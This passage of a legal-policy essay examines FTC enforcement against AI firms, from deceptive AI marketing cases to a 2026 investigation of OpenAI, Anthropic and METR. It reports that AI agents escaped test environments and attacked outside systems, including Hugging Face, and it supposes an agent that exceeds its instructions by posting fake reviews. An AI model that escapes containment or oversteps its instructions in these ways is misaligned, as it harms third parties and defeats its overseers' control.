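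The FTC announced the final order in February 2025, after Ferguson had become chair. DoNotPay had to pay the agreed $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. It also had to stop claiming without evidence that the service performs like a human professional.

An advertiser that makes a factual claim about a product implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. If it has none, the claim is deceptive. The FTC does not have to find a customer who lost a lawsuit because of a bad document, or prove that the company knew its product was poor.

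A company can be liable for not knowing how well its product works, though under the Rytr reversal it may escape liability for not knowing what its customers do. The difference is reasonable because a company chooses what to advertise and can test the product first, but has less control over its customers.

In a more recent case, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold an "AI-powered" marketing service called Active Listening. They claimed it could target local advertisements using conversations picked up by people's smart devices, and that those people had agreed to this. According to DiResta, the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

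The FTC (2026) finalised orders against the three firms on 27 August, requiring them to pay $930,000 in total, of which Cox owed $880,000. The orders also prohibit the firms from misrepresenting what their advertising services do, whether they collect voice data, and whether consumers have consented.

Both cases are consistent with the Rytr reversal, in which Ferguson and Meador cited DoNotPay with approval. The FTC alleged that each company's own statements were false or unsupported, so it did not have to predict what customers would do with the product.

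Skadden and DiResta describe several similar cases:

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| accessiBe | It exaggerated how well its AI tool could make websites meet accessibility guidelines | $1 million settlement, April 2025 |
| Workado | It sold a detector of AI-written text as suitable for general use, although the model was trained mainly to classify academic writing | Final order without a payment, August 2025 |
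| Click Profit | It falsely claimed to use advanced AI, among other deceptive practices | Judgments of more than $20 million, August 2025 |
| Air AI | It misled small businesses about likely earnings, refunds and the performance of its products | Proposed order with an $18 million judgment |

The largest sums come from schemes that promised buyers an income. In these cases the FTC can often use older rules on telemarketing and business opportunities, as it did against Air AI, so it loses little by having no rule on AI. The table is weaker evidence of how the agency would treat a major AI developer, because none of these companies makes a leading AI model and the FTC could have brought most of the cases against a seller of ordinary software that told similar lies.

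### Harm to children

The FTC has been more cautious about chatbots that act as friends or companions. On 11 September 2025, three months before it cancelled the Rytr order, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they protect children who use such products. It asked how the companies test for harm, enforce age limits, make money from users' attention and handle what users tell the chatbot.

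The agency used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting a particular company of breaking the law. It can use what it learns to open a case. Mufarrige still described the inquiry as a study in March 2026, and DiResta's August survey of the agency's AI enforcement lists no case against a companion chatbot. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

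State governments acted sooner. Curi reports that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

The study is consistent with the Rytr reversal. Ferguson and Meador had faulted the 2024 complaint for its lack of evidence, and a study lets the FTC collect evidence before accusing anyone. A lawsuit might be less consistent with the reversal, depending on its legal theory. If the FTC alleged that a company had falsely told parents its chatbot was safe, the case would resemble the one against DoNotPay.

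An unfairness case about the chatbot's design would be harder to reconcile with Rytr. If a companion chatbot gave a 13-year-old dangerous advice, no customer would come between the product and the person harmed, so Ferguson's objection to blaming toolmakers for other people's lies would not apply. But the FTC would have to treat the chatbot's words as the company's own conduct, which Ferguson and Meador did not do with the reviews Rytr's software wrote.

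The commissioners could answer that a Rytr draft could mislead people only after a subscriber published it, whereas a companion chatbot's reply reaches the child immediately. This is a good distinction, but it does not settle whether a company is the author of what its model writes.

Congress made one kind of case simpler with the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act requires online platforms to remove certain sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated deepfakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request. The FTC told senators in April that it would be ready to enforce this duty when it took effect on 19 May 2026. A platform that ignores a request can owe civil penalties for a first violation.

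The Act is consistent with the Rytr reversal because a platform's duty begins only when a victim notifies it. A platform that has received a request cannot plausibly claim it had no reason to know about the image. But the duty applies to the sites where people share images, so it does not establish when the maker of an image generator is responsible for a deepfake.

### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

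On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed a much broader investigation. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI developers' technology may pose to consumers, but quotes no formal list of suspected violations. Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had left test environments and attacked outside computer systems.

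The officials who confirmed the inquiry said those incidents did not prompt it. CBS News reports that the FTC opened it in the summer. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, adds that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A senior FTC official told Reuters that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the breach made the matter more urgent. The FTC has not said what those earlier concerns were.

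The investigation has since moved in stages:

- On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic the civil investigative demands for documents. An agency spokesperson confirmed them the next day, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.
- The FTC planned to send demands to other AI organisations later, a person familiar with the investigation told Curi.
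- On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but the agency did not name them.

The last step came on the day Anthropic was presenting its planned stock market listing to investors. Anthropic had warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models, and that the company would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thought the FTC's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the warning about scrutiny. The public evidence for this is limited, because OpenAI received a demand for documents on the same day as Anthropic and the FTC has not disclosed who else must testify.

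The role of METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates advanced AI models, is also unclear. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it as one of the organisations under investigation, while Reuters lists it among those from which the FTC planned to demand information and testimony. METR might simply be a useful witness, since an evaluator may know how a developer tested a model and what the developer learned. The FTC would probably have trouble suing METR, because the FTC Act generally covers only organisations that operate for their own or their members' profit.

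As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have sued any of the companies, settled with them or closed the investigation. The AI Action Plan's review of investigations does not cover this one because it began under the current administration. Mufarrige's remark was only about new rules.

### What the FTC would have to prove

An agent's attack on another organisation's computers does not automatically violate Section 5. The FTC's demands for marketing materials and privacy policies suggest that it is at least considering a deception case, which would require a company claim that the incidents made misleading. General advertising, such as Anthropic's description of Claude as safe, may not be enough, because customers might think it refers to the product they use and not the company's internal tests. A specific claim about how a company contains its experimental models would be much better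 evidence.

For an unfairness case, the FTC would need to show substantial injury to consumers, who would not have to be the developer's customers. In *Neovi*, a company whose website let fraudsters create cheques was liable for losses to people who had never used the site. The direct victims of the agents' attacks were organisations, so the FTC would have a stronger case if an attack had exposed people's personal data or interrupted a service they relied on.

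Under the reasoning in *Neovi*, the harm would also have to be a predictable consequence of what the developer did. A developer might argue that the first incident was unforeseeable, but that argument gets weaker with each incident it or a competitor reports. Developers that test agents on hacking tasks also have an obvious reason to expect harm if the agents escape.

A court may consider similar questions before the FTC brings a case. Walker reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face breach, accusing it of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice". Private groups cannot sue under Section 5, so a ruling would not bind the FTC, but it could show how judges view a developer's responsibility for its agents.

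### What Ferguson said about AI agents

On 25 September, five days before the FTC confirmed the investigation, Ferguson said at a Reuters event that it was not yet time for new AI laws. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson would consider new powers only if product liability and consumer protection laws proved insufficient. Even then, he did not want lawmakers to listen only to established AI companies.

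Ferguson's suspicion of those companies is part of the reason. He has accused them of trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors, according to Walker. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development. Large companies may well benefit from rules that small ones cannot afford to follow, but that does not show that the safety problems are invented, and Ferguson's own agency was investigating them.

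He objected to describing AI agents as if they were people, which he saw as a way for companies to avoid blame. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Reuters reports that he suggested developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm if those tests lead to hacks.

Consumer protection law may suit such cases better than criminal law because Section 5 of the FTC Act does not require intent. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws do not extend easily to AI agents. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who "intentionally access" a computer, and a developer whose agent broke into a system during a test may not have intended that.

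### Whether his remarks fit the Rytr dissent

In 2024 Ferguson thought the FTC should not punish a company for making a writing tool that customers might use to lie. Two years later he wanted AI companies to be held responsible for what their agents do. Whether he changed his mind depends on who was using the AI and what they had told it to do.

Suppose a hotel owner tells an AI agent to write and post 200 fake reviews, and it does. The owner has deceived shoppers, and Ferguson's remark about tools suggests that the owner is responsible. Under the set-aside order, the agent's developer would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know what the owner was doing, or if the product was deceptive by nature. Nothing Ferguson said in September contradicts this.

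He did make it harder for a developer to plead ignorance. He said that "audit trails tell the real story", referring to records of what an agent did and on whose instructions. His Rytr dissent did not discuss the company's usage records. If he now considers such records the real story, it is hard to see why a developer should be able to ignore them.

Zweifel-Keegan goes too far in saying the remark creates a "de facto federal standard" under which companies need detailed, permanent logs. A chairman's comment at a conference binds nobody, and the FTC has not said what such logs must contain. Keeping them is still sensible, because a company under investigation would struggle to show that a customer had ordered an agent's action if it had no record of the order.

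When a company tests its own agent and the agent causes harm, the company is both the maker and the user. There is no customer to blame, so the main argument of the Rytr dissent does not apply, and his September remarks are consistent with the dissent on this point. This situation is also the one most like the incidents that made the FTC's investigation urgent.

**A customer's agent exceeds its instructions.** Suppose the hotel owner asks an agent to "improve our online rating", expecting it to answer complaints and suggest repairs, but the agent posts 200 fake reviews instead. Ferguson's comparison with a tool no longer works well, because the agent, unlike a pencil, did something its user had not requested.

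The FTC could still pursue the hotel, since the false reviews promoted its rooms. The owner also chose to give the agent a vague goal and access to review sites. But the developer may be more to blame if it knew that its agents sometimes cheat to reach a goal and sold them without a warning or safeguards.

None of the three situations listed in the set-aside order quite covers that developer. It did not supply deceptive marketing material, its product has many honest uses, and it had no reason to think that this customer wanted to break the law. The order's knowledge test concerns how the customer will use the product, but the problem here is that the product may not follow the customer's instructions. The list is not exhaustive, so the FTC could still charge the developer with deception if it had advertised that its agents reliably follow instructions, or with unfairness if the injury was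 predictable and substantial.

Such an unfairness charge would probably not contradict the Rytr reversal, because the FTC would be objecting to a defect rather than a customer's choice. But the agency would again be judging what an AI product can do, which Skadden thought it had largely stopped doing.

Ferguson's argument that it was too early for the FTC to act on AI is harder to reconcile with the investigation. He repeated the argument in January 2025, when he objected to part of an FTC staff report on partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he thought the staff had started to "speculate" about effects on competition, and he quoted his Rytr dissent on giving the industry room to develop. His agency opened an inquiry into the leading developers eighteen months later, before OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

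He could reply that investigating is different from accusing, and that the facts have changed. Rytr's critics could not point to one posted review, but the developers themselves have reported attacks on real systems. That reply is fair for a case about those attacks, but it would be less convincing if the FTC charged a company over harm that an agent might cause in future.

### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

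On 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments, with Trump. Walker reports that Trump compared it to a "constitution", but that the companies had mostly agreed to do what they were already doing. The commitments are voluntary, so breaking one is not in itself illegal, but Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce them.

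The FTC can challenge a broken AI testing pledge under ordinary deception law. Suppose a developer signs a pledge to have outsiders test each new model before release, repeats the promise on the page where it sells the model to businesses, and then releases a model that no outsider has tested. The promise was a statement about the product, customers could reasonably believe it, and a bank choosing between two models might well prefer the tested one. If so, the promise was material and likely to mislead.

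The FTC has for decades held companies to their privacy policies, which companies often write without any law requiring them to. It has also brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary programmes for transferring personal data from Europe.

The theory fits the Rytr reversal easily because the company makes the promise and breaks it. It also has several limits in practice:

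- A vague promise is hard to break. The FTC could prove that a company skipped a specific test, but it would have much more trouble proving that a company had failed to follow "best practices".
- The promise has to matter to customers. A pledge made only to the president may not influence anyone's purchase. It is more likely to do so if the company uses it in advertising or sales documents.
- A company can change its mind. If it sincerely meant to keep a promise and openly withdraws it before acting differently, the FTC may have no deception to prosecute. The danger for the company lies in continuing to advertise a commitment it has abandoned.

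The first case would usually bring no civil penalty, since a promise under the accord is not an FTC rule. But the FTC could require the company to keep its promise through a consent order, with penalties for violating the order. The promise would then be legally binding on that company, though not on its competitors.

This gives companies a reason to promise little, because the FTC can check a developer's conduct against any detailed commitments it makes. A binding rule would apply to developers whether or not they had made commitments.
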